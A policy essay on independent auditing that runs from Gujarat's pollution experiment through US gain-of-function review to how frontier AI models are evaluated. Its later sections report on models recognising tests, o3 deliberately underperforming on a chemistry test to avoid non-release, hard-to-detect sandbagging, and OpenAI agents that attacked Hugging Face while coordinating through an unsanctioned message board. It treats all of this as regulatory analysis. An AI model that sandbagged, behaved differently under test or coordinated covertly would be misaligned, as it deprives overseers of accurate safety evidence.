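The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the factory and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently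 skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
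- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system to check how honest ordinary audits were. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, a pattern that did not appear in the colleges' readings.

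| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so better auditors do not explain the change.

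Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Plants probably cut pollution only where they expected a serious penalty, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was small.

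The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time. A few extremely dirty plants also account for part of the fall in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

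### From smokestacks to models and viruses

A regulator could copy the random assignment and central payment almost unchanged, but repeating the measurements would be harder. Two competent technicians who measure the same chimney a week apart should get similar numbers, which they can compare with a legal limit. When competent teams test the same AI model, their scores can differ considerably because one team wrote better instructions, and no law sets a maximum score.

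An accuracy bonus could do harm if it rewarded evaluators for agreeing with a second team. Each team would have a reason to guess what the other was going to report, and an evaluator who discovered an ability that everyone else had missed would earn less for reporting it.

It would be better to test evaluators on cases where the regulator already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who proposed in 2012 that an employer sometimes secretly change what an inspector is monitoring and see whether the inspector reports the change. An AI regulator could do this with models that researchers have trained to hide an ability behind a password. If one evaluator found the hidden ability in 17 of 20 such models and another found it in 8, the regulator could give the first a bonus and stop using the second. However, this method tests evaluators only on abilities that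 somebody thought to hide.

In biology, an inspector can repeat an assay on a strain that already exists. But most classifications are forecasts about experiments that nobody has done, and it would be reckless to make a dangerous virus just to check a forecast. A regulator could give the same proposal to a second panel that does not know the first panel's decision. It could also mix in disguised versions of old proposals whose results are known but unpublished, and count how many hazards each panel predicts.

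The small number of AI companies and evaluators is another difficulty. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well. If there were only three, a company could win favour with all of them, for instance by hiring their staff. Frequent rotation would also waste time, because an evaluator may need weeks to learn how a company runs its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need this kind of preparation.

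Evaluators also need to test what the company normally runs. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly for the day. Similarly, an AI company could give the evaluator a more cautious version of its model than the one its own staff use, unless the evaluator has a right to test both.

### One review body for American biology

The US policy of July 2026 takes the choice of reviewer away from the investigator and the university. One independent third-party review body will examine potential DGOF research for every federal agency.

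The United States Government says the body's members will be officials and experts in fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The body must provide their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, though the policy does not define a conflict or specify whether the names will be public. Intelligence and defence agencies can contribute information. The body aims to meet the 90-day target for reviews and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, with sensitive details left out.

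The body is less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research will set it up, and the policy gives it no budget of its own. It makes a recommendation, but the funding agency decides whether to award the grant. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2025, would create a separate board whose refusals would bind the agencies.

The body can audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations a year, which is the closest American equivalent of the repeat visits in Gujarat, where the rate was 20 percent. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none.

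Suppose investigators sign 20,000 negative attestations a year. Auditing a random quarter of them, at one working day each, would take about 23 full-time reviewers. The body could do better by sampling according to risk. If 1,000 of the attestations concern changes to pathogens that infect people, it could randomly audit half of those and 2 percent of the rest, for a total of 880 audits instead of 5,000. If an audit exposes a false attestation half the time, the chance of detection in the riskier group would rise from 12.5 to 25 percent. The sanction needed to deter an investigator from lying to protect a $3 million grant would then fall from $24 million to $12 million.

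The October deadline for creating the body has passed, but no charter or list of members appears to be public.

Critics of the earlier system objected that NIH had too much control over the review of work it wanted to fund. Under a 2017 framework, NIH decided which proposals to refer to a review group in its parent department. The Government Accountability Office criticised the group's lack of transparency and could not obtain even its members' names, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. Officials had a serious reason for the secrecy, as the group's chair, Chris Hassell, said that NIH staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The new body's members could face the same danger if named publicly.

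In 2016, during a federal moratorium on risky experiments, a committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, which is based on the committee's emails, members privately debated whether the proposal needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and let it through. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group and a persistent critic of this research. The emails are evidence of how carefully NIH screened its own grants, but they do not settle where COVID-19 came from.

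### Who hires the AI evaluators

Britain and the United States have institutes that test AI models at public expense. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Neither depends on fees from the companies it tests, but both have relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. This arrangement can still produce useful criticism. In 2025 British testers found several general ways around the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed the ones they reported. But a company that disliked such findings could give the testers less time with its next model, or less access to it.

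Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model without the provider's consent, either to investigate a systemic risk or to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, demand access to the model and its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. This is the closest any AI law comes to the Gujarat reform. But the Commission chooses its cases one at a time, so most models may never be evaluated this way.

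American legislators have mostly preferred private auditors whom the developer hires. Illinois was the first state to require them, in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from the start of 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The state receives a redacted report and has no explicit right to the full one.

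Assessment under California's SB 813 is voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January, and verification organisations will have to show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The state has until January 2028 to certify these organisations. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol in a public state register and let anyone report their misconduct. The register could expose auditors with bad records, but developers could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

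Neither federal proposal has passed. In the U.S. House of Representatives draft of the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license verification organisations, and each large developer would hire one to check its compliance and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The FRONTIER Act has a similar scheme for the very largest developers and a simpler annual audit for the rest.

| | Who must take part | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the government receives |
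|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | Nobody | The institute does the testing | Taxpayers | The institute's full results |
| European Commission | Any provider it decides to evaluate | The Commission | The Commission | The full results |
| Illinois law | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | A redacted report |
| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer, among licensed organisations | The developer | The full report |
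| FRONTIER Act, top tier | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, among licensed organisations | The developer | The full report |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the most careful safeguards of the American proposals. A verification organisation would have to report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not suppress a bad report or negotiate over the final version. The department could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the text seems to let it use a different organisation for this. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

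The bill also attaches consequences to evaluations. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories cleaned up because of penalties that severe.

But under both federal proposals the developer would still hire the evaluator and could hire a different one later. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still worry that an unfavourable result will lose it next year's contract. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their licences, yet 29 percent of their readings were falsely compliant. The bill also makes verification organisations immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries that they caused through wilful misconduct. That may persuade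 more organisations to apply for a licence, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main incentive for honest auditing.

The state laws may not last in their present form. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its limits on state rules could displace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

### METR and the $400,000 of credits

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

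METR's findings were unflattering, so there is no sign that the credits bought a lenient report. But OpenAI could have limited the investigation by offering fewer credits. Suppose the crucial evidence was in the records of 12 of the 1,200 agents. If OpenAI had supplied only $40,000 of credits, enough for METR to examine a random tenth of the records, METR would have had about a 28 percent chance of missing all 12.

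A private investigator also has no power to see more than the company agrees to show. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. METR could not have compelled the company to hand over the records of all the others, but a regulator with a right of access could have.

The choice of model created a separate problem, because a model from the same family as the agents might miss the same problems they do or classify their conduct as normal. An investigator can measure how often the model misses problems by having people reread some of the records it cleared. If they found problems in 3 of 100, the model had probably missed something in about 3 percent of all the records it cleared. Rerunning the analysis on a competitor's model would be a further check, but somebody would have to pay for it.

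### Whether public bodies can do the work

Governments may not have the money or the people to evaluate frontier models. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal year 2024. Twenty-five investigations with computing bills like METR's would have left nothing for salaries. AI companies also pay far more than the civil service, so a regulator may train good evaluators and then lose them to the companies they tested.

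In Gujarat, private firms took the readings, colleges checked them, and a central pool paid for the audits, so the regulator did not need to employ the auditors. An AI regulator could likewise hire METR or a university laboratory. It would need enough in-house expertise to compare evaluators and understand their reports, but not a full testing staff for every company.

A publicly paid evaluator would still need a right of access, because otherwise a company could show very little to even an excellent team assigned by the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would give a verification organisation this right, with timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and fines of up to $1 million for each day that a developer refused.

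### Captured and politically directed evaluators

A regulator has biases of its own. Its officials may hope for jobs in the industry, or may not want to admit that a model they cleared last year was dangerous. A government could also use evaluations to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. A public evaluator's priorities can also change quickly after an election. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American institute, removing the word "safety", and gave it a mission more concerned with national security and foreign competition.

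Random assignment gives some protection, because no official decides which evaluator a company gets. Legislators could add fixed terms for the people who run the lottery and require them to publish every assignment. The regulator's own testers should also have to find hidden abilities in models planted to test them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether verification organisations were independent of the industry, and Congress could ask for a similar report on their independence from politicians.

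A related worry is that evaluators with guaranteed work will become lazy. American politicians debated this after the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies had given high grades to bad mortgage securities whose issuers paid them, and in 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to securities. Opponents argued that agencies would no longer have to compete on quality. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and regulators never adopted the plan.

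Some evidence suggests that the opponents underestimated the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Still, the worry about laziness is reasonable, and a flat fee alone doesn't address it. The regulator can keep some competition by giving more assignments to evaluators who do well on planted tests.

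### Keeping secrets from leaking

Every outside evaluation exposes secrets to more people. A tester might learn how a company trained its model, or how to make the model explain a dangerous procedure. Random assignment increases this risk, because over several years a company would have to give access to several organisations instead of one it knows well.

Evaluators can do much of their work on the company's own premises, so the model's weights never leave. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict note-taking and copying during annual audits. Those limits are sensible if the evaluator can still record enough to support its conclusions. The regulator should therefore be able to overrule a security measure that prevents a proper test.

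Too much secrecy would also shield bad evaluators. The bill would exempt the largest developers' assessment reports from federal public-records law, although the companies would have to publish redacted versions. A private citizen's records requests exposed the unreported infections at Texas A&M. A regulator could keep dangerous details secret and still require every published version to name the evaluator, list the tests and say whether the evaluator agreed with the developer's rating.

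### A levy on developers

A levy can address much of the objection about money. Developers would pay into a common pool, which the regulator would use to hire the evaluators it assigned. The industry would still bear the cost, but no company could reward or punish a particular evaluator.

Suppose the regulator commissions 40 evaluations a year at $1.5 million each, including $400,000 for computing, for a total of $60 million. If the developers have combined revenue of $120 billion, a levy of 0.05 percent of revenue would cover this. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $10 million whether its model received the higher or lower rating. If the levy rose with the rating, it would add to C and give the company another reason to under-classify.

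The European Union already charges the largest online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. The fee cannot exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide annual net income, so a company with no profit pays nothing. A cap based on profit would suit AI poorly, because a company can lose billions of dollars while it trains some of the most capable models. Revenue or training compute would be a better basis for the fee. Legislators should also expect lawsuits. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the calculation method.

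An American levy could build on fees that lawmakers have already passed or proposed. Illinois will charge large frontier developers a fee when they file a disclosure statement, and the FRONTIER Act would charge one to cover the cost of registration. Congress could extend the federal fee to cover evaluations and let the Commerce Department assign the verification organisations, with little change to the rest of the bill.

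A pool does not completely remove the industry's influence. American drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992, and the agency negotiates the terms with them every five years. Critics say this makes the agency too attentive to the companies' wish for speed. A law that permanently fixed the formula for an AI levy would give developers fewer chances to demand something in return.

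In biology, the government could fund the federal review body from the grant money it already awards. One-tenth of 1 percent of $30 billion in life-sciences grants would give the body $30 million a year. That would pay for far more than 880 audits, and the body would not have to request its budget from the agencies whose grants it reviews.

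## Whether developers lie, avoid looking or read vague rules in their own favour

Paying for independent evaluators makes sense if developers' interests distort their ratings. Many biosafety professionals and virologists doubt that such distortion is the main problem. They think most wrong ratings come from unclear definitions and honest disagreement, so clearer rules, better training and professional norms would help more than sanctions.

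### Confusion as the cause

The United States Government's 2026 policy is vague in several places, and investigators could read it in their own favour. They must halt a project that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Potential DGOF research is itself defined by what might happen, so investigators have to watch for the possibility of a possibility. They must also consider "epistemic" risks, a term the policy does not define. Its examples of serious harm to society range from a surge in hospital admissions to lost trade in a farm commodity.

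Biosafety practitioners had similar complaints about the 2024 policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed a two-day workshop of 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024. The participants supported the policy's aims but said they could not tell what it covered. One asked how to define "directly" and "reasonably". Another said that researchers routinely alter the host range of harmless-looking BSL-2 organisms, so a literal reading would cover ordinary work with *E. coli*. Participants asked for worked examples from real projects, and one suggested using the graded levels of confidence that intelligence analysts use. Another had asked the White House for promised guidance on a related policy about synthetic DNA, but was told that none was coming and was invited to report back on what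 the institution decided to do.

These people were not looking for a loophole. Many were afraid that the policy covered too much.

NIH's review of its own grants in 2025 also supports their diagnosis. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, cited a *Washington Post* report that NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list of projects to suspend, although the agency's reviewers considered them safe. In a reply reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff had been asked only which projects could potentially meet the definition, but had "inappropriately" decided which ones did and shortened the list. The agency therefore rated the same experiments in two different ways without learning anything new about them.

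Part of that gap arose because the two sides were answering different questions, but it also shows that interests can raise a rating. An official who must satisfy a presidential order has as much reason to read a definition broadly as an investigator has to read it narrowly.

### What the biosafety professionals also report

*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, by Gillum, Tran and colleagues, reports the largest survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals and contains evidence that some institutions are conscientious. In March and April 2024, 541 of the 1,096 people contacted responded, including 520 in the United States. About half of the academic respondents who answered the question (93 of 180) said their institutions reviewed experiments for dual-use risks even when federal policy did not require it, compared with 27 percent of respondents from private for-profit institutions.

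Academic respondents to the survey also rated financial support for reviewing enhanced pathogens 1.83 on average, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Of the 361 respondents who answered whether their workplace did research that might create such pathogens, 44 said they did not know. Among those who said yes or no, about 4 percent of respondents who were their workplace's only biosafety specialist said yes, compared with 32 percent of those in teams of five or more. Large teams probably work at institutions with more dangerous research, but a single overworked officer may also fail to notice such research.

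Neither the survey nor the workshop can show how often ratings are wrong, or why. Both collected the opinions of safety staff, and nobody checked the ratings against the experiments themselves. The workshop's participants were predicting confusion, because the policy they discussed had not yet taken effect. Safety staff may also be unlikely to hear from an investigator who wants to keep a project out of review.

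The profession's more recent work is less reassuring about motives. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) draws on that research and on a March 2026 meeting at Arizona State University. Gillum and Vogel conclude that most institutions decide in good faith and are later judged by stricter or shifting standards. But they also report that fear of scrutiny and lost funding can lead researchers to withhold information or put off talking to biosafety staff, and that the staff sometimes soften, delay or withhold a warning because it could damage their standing. Gillum and Vogel blame the structure of the system, and they may be right. But people in that system are still responding to incentives, and a clearer definition would not by itself make it safer for them to deliver bad news.

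Gillum and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gokhan Basbug and others, which found that high-status principal investigators often resist safety requirements. Those investigators presumably understand the rules about as well as their junior colleagues.

Honest disagreement and self-interest are hard to separate because a biased reading can be sincere. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real injury case and assigned one student to each side. The students had to predict what the judge would award, and earned money for accuracy. In pairs who knew their sides before reading the file, the two predictions were more than twice as far apart as in pairs who learned them afterwards, and 28 percent of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. A virologist who has a grant at stake when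 interpreting "non-trivial likelihood" is in much the same position.

### The growth limit in EcoHealth's grant

The best-documented American case involves a numerical limit. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, received nearly $8 million from NIH between 2014 and 2021, according to The Intercept (2023), and passed some of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. Some experiments combined parts of different viruses into chimeras. In 2016, NIH asked whether the federal moratorium on gain-of-function research, then in force, covered these experiments. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and suggested that the researchers would stop and tell NIH at once if a chimera grew more than ten times (one log) better than the parent virus. NIH agreed, and the committee whose emails U.S. Right to Know obtained let the work go ahead.

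After the stricter review system of 2017 began, NIH again made the decision itself. It did not send the project for outside review because it did not expect the work to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, according to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, a January 2023 audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. So the first rating rested on a favourable reading of the rules, but NIH, as the funder, shared that reading.

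The growth limit then failed in practice. EcoHealth's fifth-year progress report was due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. NIH concluded from it that a virus had shown enhanced growth and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. HHS was more cautious about the science in a May 2024 memorandum, quoted in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. It wrote that an experiment had "possibly" exceeded the tenfold limit, and that EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute had failed to disprove this when given several chances.

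EcoHealth said that it had described related results in an April 2018 report and that NIH had not objected. It also disputed that the measurements showed faster growth. The condition named the parent virus as the comparison but did not specify a tissue, day or method. If a chimera produced 20 times as much virus as its parent in a mouse's lungs on the second day but the same amount by the eighth, an investigator could defend using either day for the comparison. HHS Office of Inspector General auditors found that NIH had given only limited guidance on how to comply.

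That part of the case does support clearer rules, but confusion about a measurement does not explain why the report was nearly two years late or why NIH took that long to ask for it. EcoHealth told the auditors that NIH had never followed up, according to The Daily Wire's *Federal Watchdog Slams Fauci's Agency And EcoHealth Over Deal With Wuhan Lab*. If so, neither side was looking. EcoHealth also said that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file the report. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) lists a forensic report on that system's logs among its evidence, and NIH said the logs showed no lockout. This dispute is the closest the case comes to an accusation of lying about the grant, and it is more about filing the report than about the virus.

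In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). The penalty came more than five years after the missed deadline, and after a pandemic had made the grant one of the most closely examined in history. The same failures on an ordinary grant might never have led to an investigation.

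### Boston University's chimeric coronavirus

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a study of a chimera they had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the virus that causes COVID-19. They wanted to find out whether the spike explained why Omicron was milder. The chimera killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. The mice were of a type bred to be highly susceptible.

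The 2017 federal framework required extra review before HHS funded work that was reasonably anticipated to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. That meant a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, which someone had made more transmissible or virulent. Whether the chimera was "enhanced" depended on which virus it was compared with, because it was deadlier than Omicron but less deadly than the original strain. The university compared it with the original strain and said that the work had made the virus less dangerous.

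The university also said it had paid for the experiments itself, so it had no duty to clear them with NIH. Federal grants had helped develop some of the tools, and the researchers had acknowledged those grants in the paper. Emily Erbelding, an official at the NIH institute involved, told the news site STAT that the grant applications had not described this work and that her institute would have wanted to discuss it beforehand. The university's own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the experiments.

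The researchers didn't hide the experiment, since they published it, and they ran the test that would reveal a danger. They interpreted a rule that allowed two readings in their own favour. A sentence specifying the baseline would have settled half of the dispute. The 2026 policy still lacks that sentence. It lists "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent" but doesn't specify which agent to use for comparison when an experiment combines two.

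### Three reviews and 49 institutions

In a survey by Gillum and colleagues, 64 people from at least 49 institutions said that their workplaces did research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Under the 2017 system, only three institutions' work had gone to HHS for review. Gillum and colleagues suggest that the respondents may have understood the term more broadly than HHS did, that most of the work may have had no federal funding, or that HHS may have been missing the vast majority of it. They say their data cannot show which explanation is right.

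The survey's wording favours the first explanation, because the survey covered research that "may generate" such a pathogen, a looser test than the framework's reasonable anticipation. But even if four-fifths of the 49 institutions answered too broadly, about 10 would remain, more than three times the number reviewed.

Private funding probably explains less. Of the 64 respondents, 23 worked for private organisations, but the percentages reported for each sector imply that about 15 of those 23 were at non-profits, which include many universities that depend on federal grants.

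The small number is also weak evidence against the investigators, because NIH could decide not to refer a project that an investigator had described accurately, as it did with EcoHealth. The definition made this easy. NSABB (2023), the federal advisory board on biosecurity, found it too narrow because it overemphasised pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. A reviewer who doubted that a pathogen met both conditions could decline to refer the project. The 2017 record therefore looks like officials reading the definition favourably, with some honest confusion among institutions, and punishing investigators would have done little to change it.

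### AI tests that reward more effort

Unclear government definitions cause less of the misclassification in AI than in pathogen research, because AI companies write most of the definitions and tests themselves. The companies' own definitions can also be unclear, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, but the more common problem is weak elicitation, where tests fail to bring out everything a model can do.

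In a March 2026 paper, Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Letting a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its performance by up to 59 percent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Using more tokens required money but no special skill. A company that stopped testing at 10 million tokens could report its score accurately and still understate what a patient attacker would get from the model.

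All testing has limits, so a low testing budget does not prove that a company was avoiding bad news. Some companies have looked hard for dangerous capabilities. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They tested that version and concluded that it still fell short of the company's High threshold. OpenAI could not have recalled the models after release, so it had an unusually strong reason to find out beforehand how dangerous they could become.

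There is better evidence that developers rush testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model that month, said it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple supporting software, and expected that more effort would raise the scores.

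Automation could explain some of the saved time. But faster computers alone don't allow a test to find in its first week the problems it used to find in its second month. Somebody must also have worked out what to look for. A company that knows this and keeps the launch date is choosing not to look for the problems, whatever its reason.

Other companies tested their models but published late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report six weeks later, in August. Because of these delays, nobody outside the companies could challenge the ratings before the public was using the models. The delays don't show that the ratings were false, and the companies may have done the tests on time. California's SB 53 now requires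 large developers to publish such a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so the same delay would now violate that law.

Outright concealment is harder to document. The most serious recent allegation of it, California's claim about OpenAI's undisclosed losses of control, is still unproven.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also understate a hazard if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use. They collected 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to sort them. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the evaluation as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

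Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In experiments that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, o3 sometimes gave deliberately wrong answers on a chemistry test after reading that a high score would keep it from being released. The researchers designed the situation to provoke this, so the experiments give little evidence of how often models do it in ordinary tests. In February 2026 Apollo gave no formal verdict on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked so often that it seemed to be in a test that Apollo thought it could not learn much without considerably more work.

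Evaluators cannot yet reliably detect a model that underperforms on purpose. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute and its partners described a game in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably identify them by questioning the models. A small amount of extra training restored the underperforming models to their full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

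A developer can be honest and still publish a rating that is too low if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. The developer becomes responsible for the error if it sees signs of this and reports the score without following them up.

### Telling the causes apart

Blind reclassification would do the most to settle the argument. An agency could take 200 past projects, remove the names, results and original ratings, and give each proposal to two outside panels. Frequent disagreement between the panels would mean the definition is unclear, but if they agreed with each other and not with the investigator, vague wording would be a poor explanation for the investigator's rating.

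The direction of the errors would be more informative, because honest confusion should produce ratings that are too high as well as too low. Suppose a higher rating would have meant one extra form for half of the 200 projects and the end of the grant for the other half.

| Invented results | Investigator rated too low | Investigator rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 projects with little at stake | 8 | 7 |
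| 100 projects with a grant at stake | 22 | 3 |

The errors in the first row look like confusion, but those in the second strongly favour the answer that kept the funding. Projects that could lose a grant are probably closer to the line between categories and harder to rate, but difficulty alone should add errors in both directions.

Outside panels have their own bias, because they lose nothing by rating someone else's work as highly hazardous. Researchers could measure this with an experiment like Babcock's. They would give scientists identical proposals, tell half of them that a positive rating leads to a ban and the other half that it leads to a short consultation, and compare the ratings.

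Reclassifying a hazardous project doesn't show whether somebody lied about it or failed to look, because either could have left it with a low rating. To find out, investigators need the laboratory's notebooks or the company's test logs. Somebody probably lied if those records contain an alarming result dated before the attestation, and nobody looked if the obvious test is missing from them.

In AI, an outside team could retest released models with ten times the computing power and some additional training. A higher score would show that the developer's tests had not drawn out the model's full ability, but not why. A better clue to the reason is how the developer runs tests it wants to do well on. If it uses 100 million tokens per task for the coding scores in its advertisements but only 10 million for the hacking tests that could trigger expensive safeguards, it can't claim it didn't know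 how to get the most out of its model.

Some of this is possible under existing rules. The United States Government policy requires funding agencies to keep records of the attestation process, and lets the White House science office and other agencies review a subset of studies to check whether the policy is applied consistently. That review could be blind, though the policy does not specify this. In the 2025 notice that began the suspensions, NIH also told its grant holders to search their own projects for dangerous gain-of-function work by 30 June. Comparing a sample of their answers with blind ratings of the same projects would take little work.

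### Which remedies reach which cause

| Cause | Where it appears in the record | Remedies that reach it | Remedies that mostly miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confusion | The Reno workshop; NIH's two lists in 2025 | Worked examples, training, thresholds, quick rulings on doubtful cases, safe harbours | Penalties, rewards for insiders |
| Favourable reading | Boston University; NIH's referrals after 2017 | Thresholds, a reviewer with nothing at stake, a burden of proof judged by outsiders | Penalties that require intent |
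| Not looking | EcoHealth's late report; short AI tests | Burden of proof, assigned evaluators, penalties for negligence | Clearer definitions, penalties for deliberate lies |
| Lying | Alleged more often than proved | Penalties combined with audits, protection and rewards for insiders | Training, clearer definitions |
| A model that holds back | Laboratory demonstrations | Evaluators with the access to train the model further | Almost anything aimed at the developer's honesty |

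The second-to-last row needs some caution. Successful lies leave no public record, so the scarcity of proven cases in both fields is better evidence that lies are hard to detect than that developers are honest. By contrast, published papers and policies often contain evidence that a developer read a vague rule in its own favour.

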